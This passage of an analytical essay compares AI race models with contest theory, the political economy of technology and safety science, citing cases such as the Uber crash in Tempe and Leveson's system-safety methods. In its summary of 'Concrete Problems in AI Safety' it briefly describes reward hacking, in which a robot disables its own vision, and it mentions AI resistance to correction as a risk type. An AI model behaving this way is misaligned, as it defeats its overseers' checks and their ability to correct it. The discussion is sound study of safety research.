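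The common danger changes the teams' behaviour only when enmity, e, is below 1. At e = 1, a team that loses gets nothing whether the winner's AI works or causes a disaster, so it behaves exactly as it would if a failed AI hurt only its builder, as in the older work on risky research. When e is below 1, a loser has some reason to hope that the winner was careful. The common danger matters to people outside the race at every level of enmity.

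It is fairer to say that Armstrong and colleagues overlooked contest theory than that they reinvented it. They offered a simple model of an AI arms race and did not claim to be the first to model races. But contest theory would have led them to question an assumption behind their advice on information.

### Luck, time and the rival's next move

That assumption is that the highest score always wins. Tullock's full formula includes a setting for how far spending, as opposed to luck, decides the outcome, and economists had been varying it for decades. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, put a setting of this kind into the Oxford model for two states. If one state's score is k<sub>1</sub> and the other's is k<sub>2</sub>, the first wins with probability

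e<sup>mk<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>mk<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>mk<sub>2</sub></sup>),

where e is now the mathematical constant and m is "decisiveness". A state that leads by 0.1 has a 52 per cent chance of winning at m = 1, 65 per cent at m = 6, and 99 per cent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the results converge on those of the 2013 paper.

Only half of the finding on information still holds in general after this change. States that know nothing, even about themselves, are never in more danger than states that know only their own capability. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that knowing a rival's capability as well is more dangerous only when the race is highly decisive, and in the example they plot the switch comes at m = 6. States that learn a rival's capability may find that they are far apart and compete less hard, or that they are close and abandon caution. The first effect,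 which calms the race, is stronger when luck plays a large part. Advice to keep capabilities secret could therefore be right for some races and harmful in others.

They suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology comes within reach. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the American programme prioritised speed. The example fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would explain the hurry and the secrecy just as well.

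In the Oxford model, teams choose only once. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, let two states learn over time. In each period a state can deploy the technology now, in a more powerful or a safer version, or wait until it understands the technology better. They compare their model with the patent-race literature and find that the social loss in theirs comes from the shared risk, rather than mostly from research spending by firms that don't win. A state that is far behind, or not very hostile to the leader, doesn't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. But a capable laggard that strongly fears the leader's victory will cut corners, so the risk can fall if it draws level. Cabral had seen a similar pattern in commercial research. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players of a simplified race game also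 made unsafe choices when they were losing ground. A game with modest stakes is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that the laggard's temptation to cut corners isn't just a product of the mathematics.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can raise the total risk, because states then deploy versions they would otherwise have held back. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements reduce the risk, and this point comes sooner when enmity is high. Economists had debated the same effect since 1975, when Sam Peltzman argued that drivers respond to compulsory car-safety features by driving less carefully. In a related model, *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard can agree not to pursue a dangerous technology in return for the leader's other discoveries, and under some conditions both sides have reason to keep the bargain.

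Not every later model drew on economics. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy successful strategies. Its 43 references include the Oxford paper and an article on imitation that Fudenberg co-wrote, but nothing on patent races. Some developers in the model take precautions, some ignore them and work faster, and others begin safely and then copy their rival's last move.

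Suppose that ignoring precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If the prize is close and large, two reckless developers do better than two careful ones when the chance of a setback is below 1/3, since 1.5 × (1 − 1/3) = 1. If the chance is above 0.78, caution spreads without regulation. Between 1/3 and 0.78, everyone would be better off being careful, but recklessness spreads anyway, and Han and colleagues think regulation helps only in this range. When the prize is distant, the problem in the middle range is too much caution, and they think regulators should encourage risk-taking.

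This conclusion is striking because the model's idea of welfare is so narrow. In the main version, a setback hurts only the reckless developer. The authors also examine setbacks that all the competitors share, and find the same zones for a race with a close prize. In both versions, welfare means the developers' average gain. If a failure could also kill bystanders, caution would be better for society at much lower levels of risk, and regulation would help over a wider range.

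Results in work from 2026 depend just as much on assumptions about what each side wants. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats competition between two countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. It defines a country's security as the country's own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out disaster, so safety falls to the minimum, as expected. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a country a payoff of 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage and plays the same role as enmity. This paper includes disaster in the calculation and concludes that self-interest could lead both countries to accept a moratorium.

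By 2026 some economists were treating the two literatures as one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites Loury, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz, alongside Armstrong and colleagues, and calls the neglect of safety under competition a familiar mechanism. It claims to add an estimate of how much of the pressure to race comes from impatience, ignoring the harm to others, and the contest itself. It also describes new work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. That finding supports the 2013 advice to merge teams, at least where total resources are fixed.

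In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. Each advance raises a firm's profits but adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. While the risk is low compared with the growth in profits, a firm carries on whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would rather stop, provided the other stops too. The race ends at a definite point if each firm can see immediately when the other stops. If they find out too slowly, they may never stop, in which case disaster is certain.

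Openness usually helps here, whereas it usually hurts in the 2013 model. One reason is that the Oxford teams learn how strong their rivals are, while these firms learn whether a rival has stopped. Faster detection can still backfire when firms only partly trust each other, because each may prefer to wait until it has seen the other stop.

Their second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms slow down, pause and start again while safety research advances at a steady speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. Both firms race if the risk is low enough. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they can keep to the pace of safety research without a government forcing them. At risk levels in between, either outcome can be an equilibrium. Firms find restraint harder when they can hide their most advanced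 systems, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

All these models assume that AI development is a race, which some scholars dispute. Even on that assumption, "low" risk means low compared with profits. Suppose that two evenly matched firms would see profits grow by 10 per cent a year if they raced, but by 6 per cent if they kept to the pace of safety research. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the firms do better by holding back together only if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 4 per cent a year, or about one in three over a decade. The formula counts only the firms' lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of the harm to everyone else.

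## What does the political economy of technology explain that race models leave out?

A race model starts after people have already made several political choices. Armstrong and colleagues begin with n teams that all want the same technology, value winning at 1 and dislike a rival's victory by an amount e. Political economists of technology ask how those numbers came about, as well as who paid for the teams, who profits if one of them wins, who gains from the fear of a rival, and who chose this technology over the alternatives.

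David Noble's history of machine tools shows what race models leave out. Managers and the Air Force wanted tools that could be programmed from an office. Small firms made up 83 per cent of American metalworking in 1971, and many of them struggled to afford the new equipment. A race model of automation might predict how quickly larger firms would buy it, but would have to take the office-programmed design as given.

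### Missiles that hit silos

An inertial guidance system steers a missile without any outside signal. Onboard instruments measure every change in the missile's motion, and a computer uses these measurements to calculate its position. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie traced this technology through successive nuclear weapons and argued that their growing accuracy was neither natural nor inevitable.

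In the late 1940s some physicists doubted that inertial navigation could work over long distances. Charles Stark Draper, who ran an instrument laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent years persuading the armed services to pay for it. The services then wanted different levels of accuracy. The Navy designed Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile, mainly to retaliate against cities, which are large targets. The Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet bases and missile silos, which takes far more precision. The Navy later took up that mission too, with Trident II. Airlines also used inertial navigation, but they cared more about reliability and repair costs, and many moved to laser gyroscopes.

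A bigger warhead could also make up for poorer accuracy in destroying a silo. By a common rule of thumb, a warhead's effect on a hardened target is proportional to Y<sup>2/3</sup>/d<sup>2</sup>, where Y is its explosive power and d is its typical miss distance. Halving d therefore has the same effect as multiplying Y by eight. Soviet designers had less precise guidance and relied more on big warheads.

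A race model of this history, with two states that each have a capability score, could explain why neither stopped. It would leave out the rivalry between the American services, which increased the demand for accuracy. It would also treat Trident II simply as a better Polaris. But a submarine missile that can destroy silos gives the other side a new reason to fear a first strike, so the danger depended on the kind of improvement as well as its size.

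### The race that Germany won

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton complained that histories of technology dwell on inventions and neglect the things people actually used. One of his examples is the V-2 rocket, which Germany fired at London and Antwerp in 1944 and 1945. Germany was years ahead of every other country in long-range ballistic missiles, while its army still depended on more than a million horses. The V-2 carried about a tonne of explosive and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Edgerton points out that more people died making it, most of them concentration-camp prisoners, than died in the attacks.

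Applied to this contest, Armstrong and colleagues' model would give Germany the highest score and the prize. It would not show that the prize was worth very little during the war, or that people with no say in the project died because of it. Long-range rockets became decisive only when the United States and the Soviet Union, which had both recruited German rocket engineers, could put nuclear warheads on them. Being first can matter enormously, as it did with the atomic bomb in 1945. But the value of winning depends on what the winner can do with the technology, and a modeller who sets that value at 1 has assumed it from the start.

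### Does technology follow a fixed path?

Cremer and Kemp accuse existential-risk studies of technological determinism. In their account, leading texts treat dangerous technologies as the product of nearly autonomous progress, so researchers seldom study who drives that progress and dismiss bans as hopeless. They cite Bostrom's 2009 "technological completion conjecture", which holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability unless technological development stops. They also find it inconsistent that the same researchers are often willing to restrict dangerous biology experiments but not AI, and suspect this is because AI is central to the future those researchers hope for.

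Cremer and Kemp offer two main counterexamples. During the Vietnam War, the United States seeded clouds to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention banned hostile uses of weather modification, and they say it seems to have curtailed further research. In the second example, from early industrial Britain, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired steam engines. Mill owners adopted steam anyway because they could put the engines in towns full of people desperate for work.

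The water-mill case is good evidence against the idea that the technically best machine wins, but weaker evidence against the idea that competition decides, because owners with a cheaper and more dependent workforce could undersell the others. The weather convention shows that states can agree to stop, but it is weak evidence of whether they would give up something they thought decisive. Cloud seeding had given the American forces little clear advantage, so governments gave up little by renouncing it, and the convention still allows peaceful uses.

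A paper that Cremer and Kemp themselves cite complicates the charge that AI governance research is determinist. Allan Dafoe examined determinism at length in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), three years before his research agenda. He reviewed 60 works, the 20 that Google Scholar ranked highest in each of three leading journals of science and technology studies, the discipline where determinism has its fiercest critics. He thought that scholars mostly used the word to dismiss one another, and that both sides could be right, depending on the scale at which they looked. A historian studying one laboratory sees designers and sponsors bargaining over choices, whereas someone comparing whole societies over centuries may see the same kinds of technology win repeatedly.

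Dafoe proposed a mechanism for the second pattern and called it military-economic adaptationism. Societies can organise their technology in many ways, but those that fall too far behind in wealth or weapons come under pressure to copy their rivals or submit to them. Japan's rulers, for example, let the manufacture of guns dwindle during two centuries of relative isolation and peace. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a Western-style army and arms industry within a few decades.

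Cremer and Kemp call this view more sophisticated, but say it also leads researchers to disregard the option of stopping. It doesn't have to, because if competition narrows the choices, a treaty that weakens competition can widen them again. The theory also suggests which bans will be hard to keep. Taylor Dotson (2015), who criticised determinism as antidemocratic, cited Dafoe's article on a different point, how social processes lead people to believe they have no choice.

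In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) argued that people often adopt a technology because they expect it to succeed, and thereby help it succeed. His example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a microchip. Engineers and investors planned around it, which helped make it true, although he adds that many technological prophecies still fail. A race model leaves this effect out because its teams already know the finishing line exists and only have to reach it.

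Allan Dafoe, a founder of AI governance research, knew this literature unusually well. The Oxford race model, which came out two years before his 2015 article, cites no history of technology. Knowing the literature did not oblige Dafoe to agree with it. His 2018 worry that competition could push everyone to give up what they value is close to the mechanism in his 2015 article. He had read the other side, so a critic who dislikes his conclusion has to argue with the conclusion itself.

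### Steering research

In 2002, Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" as an alternative to stopping technology. People would speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, so that, for instance, defences against a new weapon arrive before the weapon spreads. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell, years ahead, which unbuilt technologies will be dangerous. They also ask why adjusting the speeds of many linked technologies across the world should be easier than banning a few.

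Economists have a theory of how such steering could work. John Hicks suggested in 1932 that high wages prompt inventors to save labour. From the late 1990s Daron Acemoglu developed a fuller theory of "directed technical change", in which researchers choose projects by their expected profit. In 2012 Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous applied it to clean and dirty energy. Leaving out the terms for how fast each kind of research advances, their result looks like this:

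profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = (1 + q)(A<sub>c</sub>/A<sub>d</sub>)<sup>k</sup>

A<sub>c</sub> and A<sub>d</sub> are the productivity of clean and dirty technology, q is a subsidy for clean research, and k is above zero when one kind of energy can easily replace the other. Suppose k is 1 and clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology. Researchers will switch only if the subsidy at least doubles their profit from clean research. If the government waits until clean technology is a quarter as productive, the subsidy has to quadruple that profit. Once clean technology catches up, the government can withdraw the subsidy and researchers will keep working on it.

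This partly answers Cremer and Kemp. A government can permanently change the direction of research with temporary measures, without foreseeing each invention. It must still be able to tell clean technologies from dirty ones. A carbon tax works because inspectors can measure emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide, but nobody has a similar unit for how dangerous an AI system is.

The formula also depends on one technology replacing the other, whereas many AI safety techniques are additions to the systems they protect. When two technologies work together in this way, k falls below zero and profit draws researchers towards whichever lags behind, but only if customers pay for it. They will not pay enough for protection that mostly benefits strangers. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors, including Dafoe, divided protective technologies into those that make a dangerous technology safer, those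 that defend against it and those that substitute for it. The economics of clean energy fits the substitutes best. For the additions, Stafford and colleagues found a further problem, which is that safer versions encourage states to deploy technologies they would otherwise have held back.

Bostrom stated a goal, and the economists worked out the incentives that would serve it, so I would call this overlap rather than reinvention.

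### Is it an arms race?

Some of the earliest objections to race language came from researchers close to the early field. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), both at Cambridge, warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that both a real race and mere talk of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They looked for descriptions of the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage cooperation instead. Heather Roff, also at Cambridge, went further a year later in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Mecklin (2019), in *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, quotes her view that competition across whole economies "is not really an arms race", and that treating it as a military matter could lead governments into conflict.

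Security analysts made similar points. *The Algorithms of August*, an essay that the Washington think tank CNAS republished in 2018, predicted many AI arms races instead of one, because AI is more like electricity than a battleship. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), agreed that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, but thought armies might skimp on testing if they believed they were in a race. Others defended the phrase "arms race". CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of AI rhetoric, lists a 2020 article by Crispin Rovere arguing that the AI race is one.

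In the late 1950s American politicians and Air Force officers warned of a "missile gap", claiming that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. In the Oxford model, teams may not know their rivals' strength, but they are never confidently wrong about it, and nobody inside a team benefits from such an error.

AI companies can use the same reasoning. An essay in TIME described the worry that if a careful laboratory pauses, a more reckless one, perhaps in China, may control the future. Any company that considers itself careful can make this argument. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that the arms race lowers the level of safety people demand of AI in critical infrastructure, an effect that earlier critics of the race had missed.

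### Being first and being widely used

In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (2017), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, Conn said that whoever achieves a breakthrough first wins. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who worked with Dafoe's group at Oxford, came to doubt that this is true of countries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that general-purpose technologies shift the balance of power through diffusion, as they spread across an economy. Before the First World War, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook its rivals economically. Ding credits this to the spread of machine tools through many American industries and to a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers who could use them.

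A country can gain more from a worse AI system if more of its economy uses it. If one country's AI raises the productivity of the firms that use it by 30 per cent, and a fifth of the economy uses it, the national gain is 6 per cent. If another country's AI raises productivity by only 20 per cent, but three-fifths of the economy uses it, the national gain is 12 per cent. Ding applied this argument to China in a 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk.

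Narayanan and Kapoor reach a related conclusion about AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish the invention of a method from its use in products and its spread through society, and they find that this spread is slow where mistakes are dangerous. If they and Ding are right, a government that delays a release by six months to test it loses little. The main question is whether AI will spread like machine tools. Ding's cases took decades and needed trained workers. A system that could do the skilled work itself, or that gave its owner a sudden advantage in cyber-operations, would make a short lead much more valuable.

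### Who owns the runners

In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported on Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The investors received rights to shares or revenue, and the developers agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud computing. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued the same year that the industry tends towards a few suppliers, because training a leading model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little.

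These findings change the meaning of n and e. Google competes with Anthropic but also gains if Anthropic does well, so it should mind losing to Anthropic less than losing to a company it has no stake in. In the Oxford model, this makes the race safer, as does having fewer rivals. Political economists object that the same concentration gives a few companies power over customers, workers and governments. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argued in 2025 that companies invoke the race with China to win public support and escape regulation. A race model that measures only the chance of disaster will count mergers as an improvement, however the merged company uses its power.

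### What race models explain better

Political economists can usually find an interest that explains a decision after it has been made. Race models predict decisions in advance, and they do best when there are few rivals, each can observe the others, and each fears the others' success.

The hydrogen bomb is such a case. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the government's main scientific advisers on atomic energy, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build it. President Truman approved the work in January 1950, and by well-known accounts the deciding question for him was whether the Russians could build one too. The Air Force and some scientists had lobbied hard for the bomb, so interests mattered here as well, but their argument would have been much weaker without a rival.

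Google's response to ChatGPT is a more recent example. Google had built similar systems but held them back, partly for fear of embarrassment. It announced a competitor within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Google felt threatened because it earned money from search advertising, and it acted when it did because a rival had moved first. OpenAI also hurried, but ownership is a poor explanation of why, since the company had begun as a non-profit that promised to put safety before speed.

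## Which problems posed as new in AI safety had safety science already studied?

In the Oxford race model, each team chooses its own level of safety, a number between 0 and 1. Safety scientists study why organizations struggle to be as safe as they intend to be. Many of the companies and agencies in their case histories had decided to be safe and believed they were, but had a disaster anyway. Several critics think AI researchers ignored this work and then presented some of its problems as new. Their criticism is mostly of technical AI safety, and AI governance research has a better record on this point.

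### Three theories of accidents

Charles Perrow based his theory of normal accidents on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. After a fault in the water supply, a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close had been sent, but the operators thought the valve had closed. Their instruments seemed to show too much water in the reactor, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

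Perrow calls a system complex if its parts can interact in ways the operators cannot see, and tightly coupled if there is no slack between steps. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a university is complex but loosely coupled. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so he expects occasional major accidents however careful their staff are. Extra safeguards may not help, since they add parts that can interact. He thinks society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

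In the 1980s Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, at Berkeley, noticed that some organisations run such systems with very few disasters. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear plant and aircraft carriers, and called these high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop the landings. When a sailor on the *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck, officers diverted the aircraft to bases on land until someone found it, then commended him. The Berkeley researchers predict that constant training, overlapping checks and attention to small faults can keep a dangerous system safe for a very long time.

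In his 1993 study of American nuclear weapons, Scott Sagan tested both theories. There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, as the Berkeley group would expect. But Sagan found many close calls, some of them caused by safety measures. In 1968, for example, a bomber circling to monitor an early-warning radar in Greenland crashed nearby with four hydrogen bombs aboard. Sagan concluded that the evidence gave more support to Perrow's theory.

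Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that both schools confuse safety with reliability, which only means that parts do what their specifications require. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the jolt of its legs unfolding produced the same signal as a landing, and the software shut off the engines about 40 metres up. The software followed its requirements, but nobody had written a requirement to ignore that jolt.

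Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. An analyst first lists the losses that must not happen. The analyst then finds the hazards, which are the states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst likely conditions, and turns each one into a constraint. If the hazard is a train moving with its doors open, the constraint is that the train must not move until they are shut. Finally, the analyst works out who or what enforces each constraint, from the machine itself through managers to regulators. Leveson calls this arrangement the safety control structure.

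Everyone who enforces a constraint needs a goal, a way to act, feedback and an accurate model of the process they control. Accidents often occur when the model no longer matches the process, as happened at Three Mile Island. Leveson is more hopeful than Perrow because designers can look for many dangerous interactions in advance and remove them.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driving seat had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published a detailed account.

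An analyst looking for a faulty component would start with the software. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

At 43 miles an hour, the car covered about 19 metres a second. If hard braking slows a car by 7 metres per second every second, it could have stopped in about 26 metres, so the software could have waited roughly four seconds after first detecting her and still stopped the car in time. It identified the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Even then, immediate hard braking would have cut the collision speed to about 15 miles an hour, but Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay to prevent needless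 emergency stops, and the car hit her at about 40. The component analyst would recommend a better classifier and a shorter delay.

A system-safety analyst would begin with the loss, which is the death of someone on the road. The hazard is a car approaching a person when neither the computer nor the operator will brake in time. The constraint is that one of them must always brake in time, and several people and devices could have enforced it.

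| Who or what could have prevented the crash | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Uber's driving software | Provision for people crossing anywhere; a warning to the operator during the one-second delay |
| The Volvo's own emergency braking | Power to act, because Uber had switched it off while the computer was driving |
| The operator | A colleague, since Uber had cut the crew from two to one; an effective check on her attention |
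| Uber's managers | A proper risk assessment before they cut the crew; regular review of the cameras that filmed operators |
| The state of Arizona | Adequate supervision of road tests |

The component analyst's repairs would probably have saved Herzberg, but they would do less for the next person the software misread in a new way. A second operator or working emergency brakes might save both. But the longer list of missing controls is easy to write after a crash, and it does not show which one mattered most.

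The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as a contributing factor. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", a person who has little control over a system but absorbs the blame when it fails.

### The cleaning robot

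*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set much of the early agenda for technical AI safety. The paper defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that can emerge when designers give a system the wrong objective, train it carelessly or make some other machine-learning error. It describes five research problems and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

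- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster route.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should ask before it throws away someone's belongings, but it cannot ask about every sweet wrapper.
- **Safe exploration.** It tries out new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket.
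- **Distributional shift.** It learned its habits in an office and carries them into a factory, where they are dangerous.

Leveson had already described a problem very close to the last of these. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up within a minute of launch because its guidance software came from the slower Ariane 4 and could not handle the new rocket's speed. Reward hacking also resembles an older problem, since an objective that rewards the wrong thing is a flawed requirement. Leveson wrote in 2012 that nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

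Machine learning makes both problems harder. A learning system searches for ways to score well, so it can find gaps in its instructions that ordinary software would never reach. A safety engineer can list the hazards of a pump, but an office robot could damage so many things that Amodei and colleagues wanted it to learn what to leave alone. Leveson discusses neither this kind of search nor the idea of a robot learning what to avoid.

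Amodei and colleagues cite 170 works, including econometrics, control theory and the formal verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but nothing by Perrow, Leveson or the Berkeley group. They say that accidents of this kind arise in almost any engineering discipline, but their source is a blog post by one of the paper's authors. Leveson's publisher had put her book online for free. Reading it would probably not have changed their five problems, but it would probably have changed their definition of an accident, which leaves out a tired operator, a manager who cuts the crew or a state that does not supervise the tests. I would call this overlooking the older literature. The closest match to reinvention is distributional shift, but Amodei and colleagues did not claim to have discovered it and reviewed a good deal of earlier statistical work on it.

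### Real accidents against the list

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe 2024), a workshop paper from 2020, compared three of the five problems with real cases. For safe exploration, it discussed the Uber crash and a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. Both cars were in effect being tested in public, so people should have expected the software to fail, and the public needed protection when it did. Both had a human who could intervene, a safeguard AI researchers had already proposed. It failed because people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

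Their example of side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. Netflix released viewing records for the contest, and a subscriber sued over the exposure of private information. The harm came from building the system, not from anything the system did. A company may also knowingly accept such a harm because other people will bear it, which is hard to describe as a gap between a designer's intentions and the result.

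Raji and Dobbe illustrate the problem of scalable oversight with IBM's Watson, which a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million trying to turn into an adviser for doctors. Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles because privacy law prevented it from using patients' records. When regulators approved an important new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, there were too few cases to change Watson's advice. Raji and Dobbe suggest that such failures ended the project. The drug cannot have been the reason, because they date its approval to 2018 and their own source reported the centre's break with IBM in 2017.

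They also treat Uber's safety culture as the official cause of the Tempe crash, but the NTSB listed it as a contributing factor. Three hand-picked problems cannot show how often organisational failures outweigh technical ones, but the cases do establish that a list of machine-learning problems is a poor guide to why people died.

### Seven lessons from Leveson

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made the case at greater length two years later. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI.

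1. Reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.
2. Accidents involve the whole arrangement of people, machines and institutions, so a chain of events leading back to one root cause explains too little.
3. Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk or to communicate it.
4. Operators make errors because of the conditions they work in, so managers should change the conditions.
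5. Software can work exactly as its specification requires and still be dangerous.
6. Systems drift towards higher risk, especially under pressure to cut costs, and managers can watch for the signs.
7. Blame is the enemy of safety, because frightened people do not report problems.

The third lesson conflicts most directly with ordinary machine learning, where developers train a model to be right as often as possible. A model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time makes 1,000 mistakes in a million decisions, and the percentage does not show whether those are misspelled names or false accusations of fraud. Dobbe's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. Many had to sell their homes or cars. Dobbe argues that the system had no safeguards, used illegitimate inputs and did not model what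 an accusation does to a family. A constraint that no family be punished without a proper chance to appeal would have protected them even if the model had been no more accurate.

Safety scientists, however, disagree about this lesson. American nuclear regulators have used probabilistic risk assessment since the 1970s, but an AI researcher who consulted the older literature would have found safety scientists arguing over the method.

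Dobbe says that the lessons "have yet to be absorbed" in AI, based on his own survey of research and policy proposals, but he does not report a count. He also warns that engineers will find Leveson's methods hard to apply to AI systems because the systems are so flexible, and suggests that an honest attempt to apply them might sometimes show that engineers should not use AI at all.

### Counting the papers

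In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined the common assumption that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They searched two large research databases, Web of Science and Scopus, and closed the search on 1 November 2023. They looked for titles, abstracts and keywords that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and with terms for stages in a system's life, such as design or deployment. The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. After reading through the collection in two stages, they kept 383 papers, about one in seven.

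A map of which words appear together in those papers has four clusters. Two are about people and society, including trust and accountability, and machines that learn by trial and error under constraints. The other two are about classification and adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a model. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers into eight types of risk. Noise and unusual data were the most common, and undesirable behaviour, which includes a system's resistance to correction, was the least common. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety extends older work on the safety of technology, and match the clusters with aviation and medical safety, control theory, reliability engineering and cybersecurity.

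Their evidence is better for the breadth of AI safety research than for its link with older fields. Peer-reviewed work on AI safety clearly covers much more than extinction, though their search favoured that result, because "robust" is a common word in ordinary machine learning and the review left out most preprints and the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Their evidence for the link with older fields is that the aims and methods are similar, which does not show that AI researchers had read any safety engineering. Leveson's central complaint is that engineers mistake reliability for safety, so a match with reliability engineering would not impress her.

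Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, made that complaint about the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts wrote for governments and published in January 2025. The report defines system safety and says that managing AI risk requires it. Dobbe welcomed this but pointed out that the executive summary omits the advice. The report concentrates on technical methods, which it admits have serious limitations and cannot reliably prevent even plainly unsafe outputs. Dobbe replies that more reliable outputs would still not amount to safety. A chatbot that always answers chemistry questions correctly is reliable, but it could help a poisoner. An unreliable translation program does little harm if people use it only to follow foreign films.

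Dobbe ends by calling "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Engineers cannot list a system's hazards without knowing what people will use it for, and a general-purpose model has no fixed use. That seems right about a model on its own, but electricity has no fixed use either, and governments made it tolerably safe through rules on wiring, appliances and electricians. Leveson would approach the problem the same way, so Dobbe's own tradition gives more reason for hope than his slogan does. His disagreement with the 96 experts is also about emphasis, because they had not overlooked system safety.

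### Lessons from older disasters

The broadest version of this criticism came in July 2026. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) say that people worried about AI safety often assume that AI is too alien for traditional safety concepts and that they must start from scratch. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model performs.) They identify six habits that have led to disasters elsewhere and that they see in AI companies: underestimating risks, rewarding growth over caution, working in a permanent rush, suppressing bad news, assuming that safe components make a safe system, and pushing responsibility down to operators and users.

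Their example of suppressed bad news is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank badly, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. Their example of poor risk perception in AI is a program that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers worried about bias, but they used patients' past medical costs to measure how sick they were. Black patients had spent less on care for equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs.

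Kroll and colleagues chose their cases because something had gone wrong. Many companies rush and hide bad news without a catastrophe, so case histories of disasters cannot show how much these habits raise the risk. The Berkeley researchers studied organisations that succeeded, which provides some of the missing comparison.

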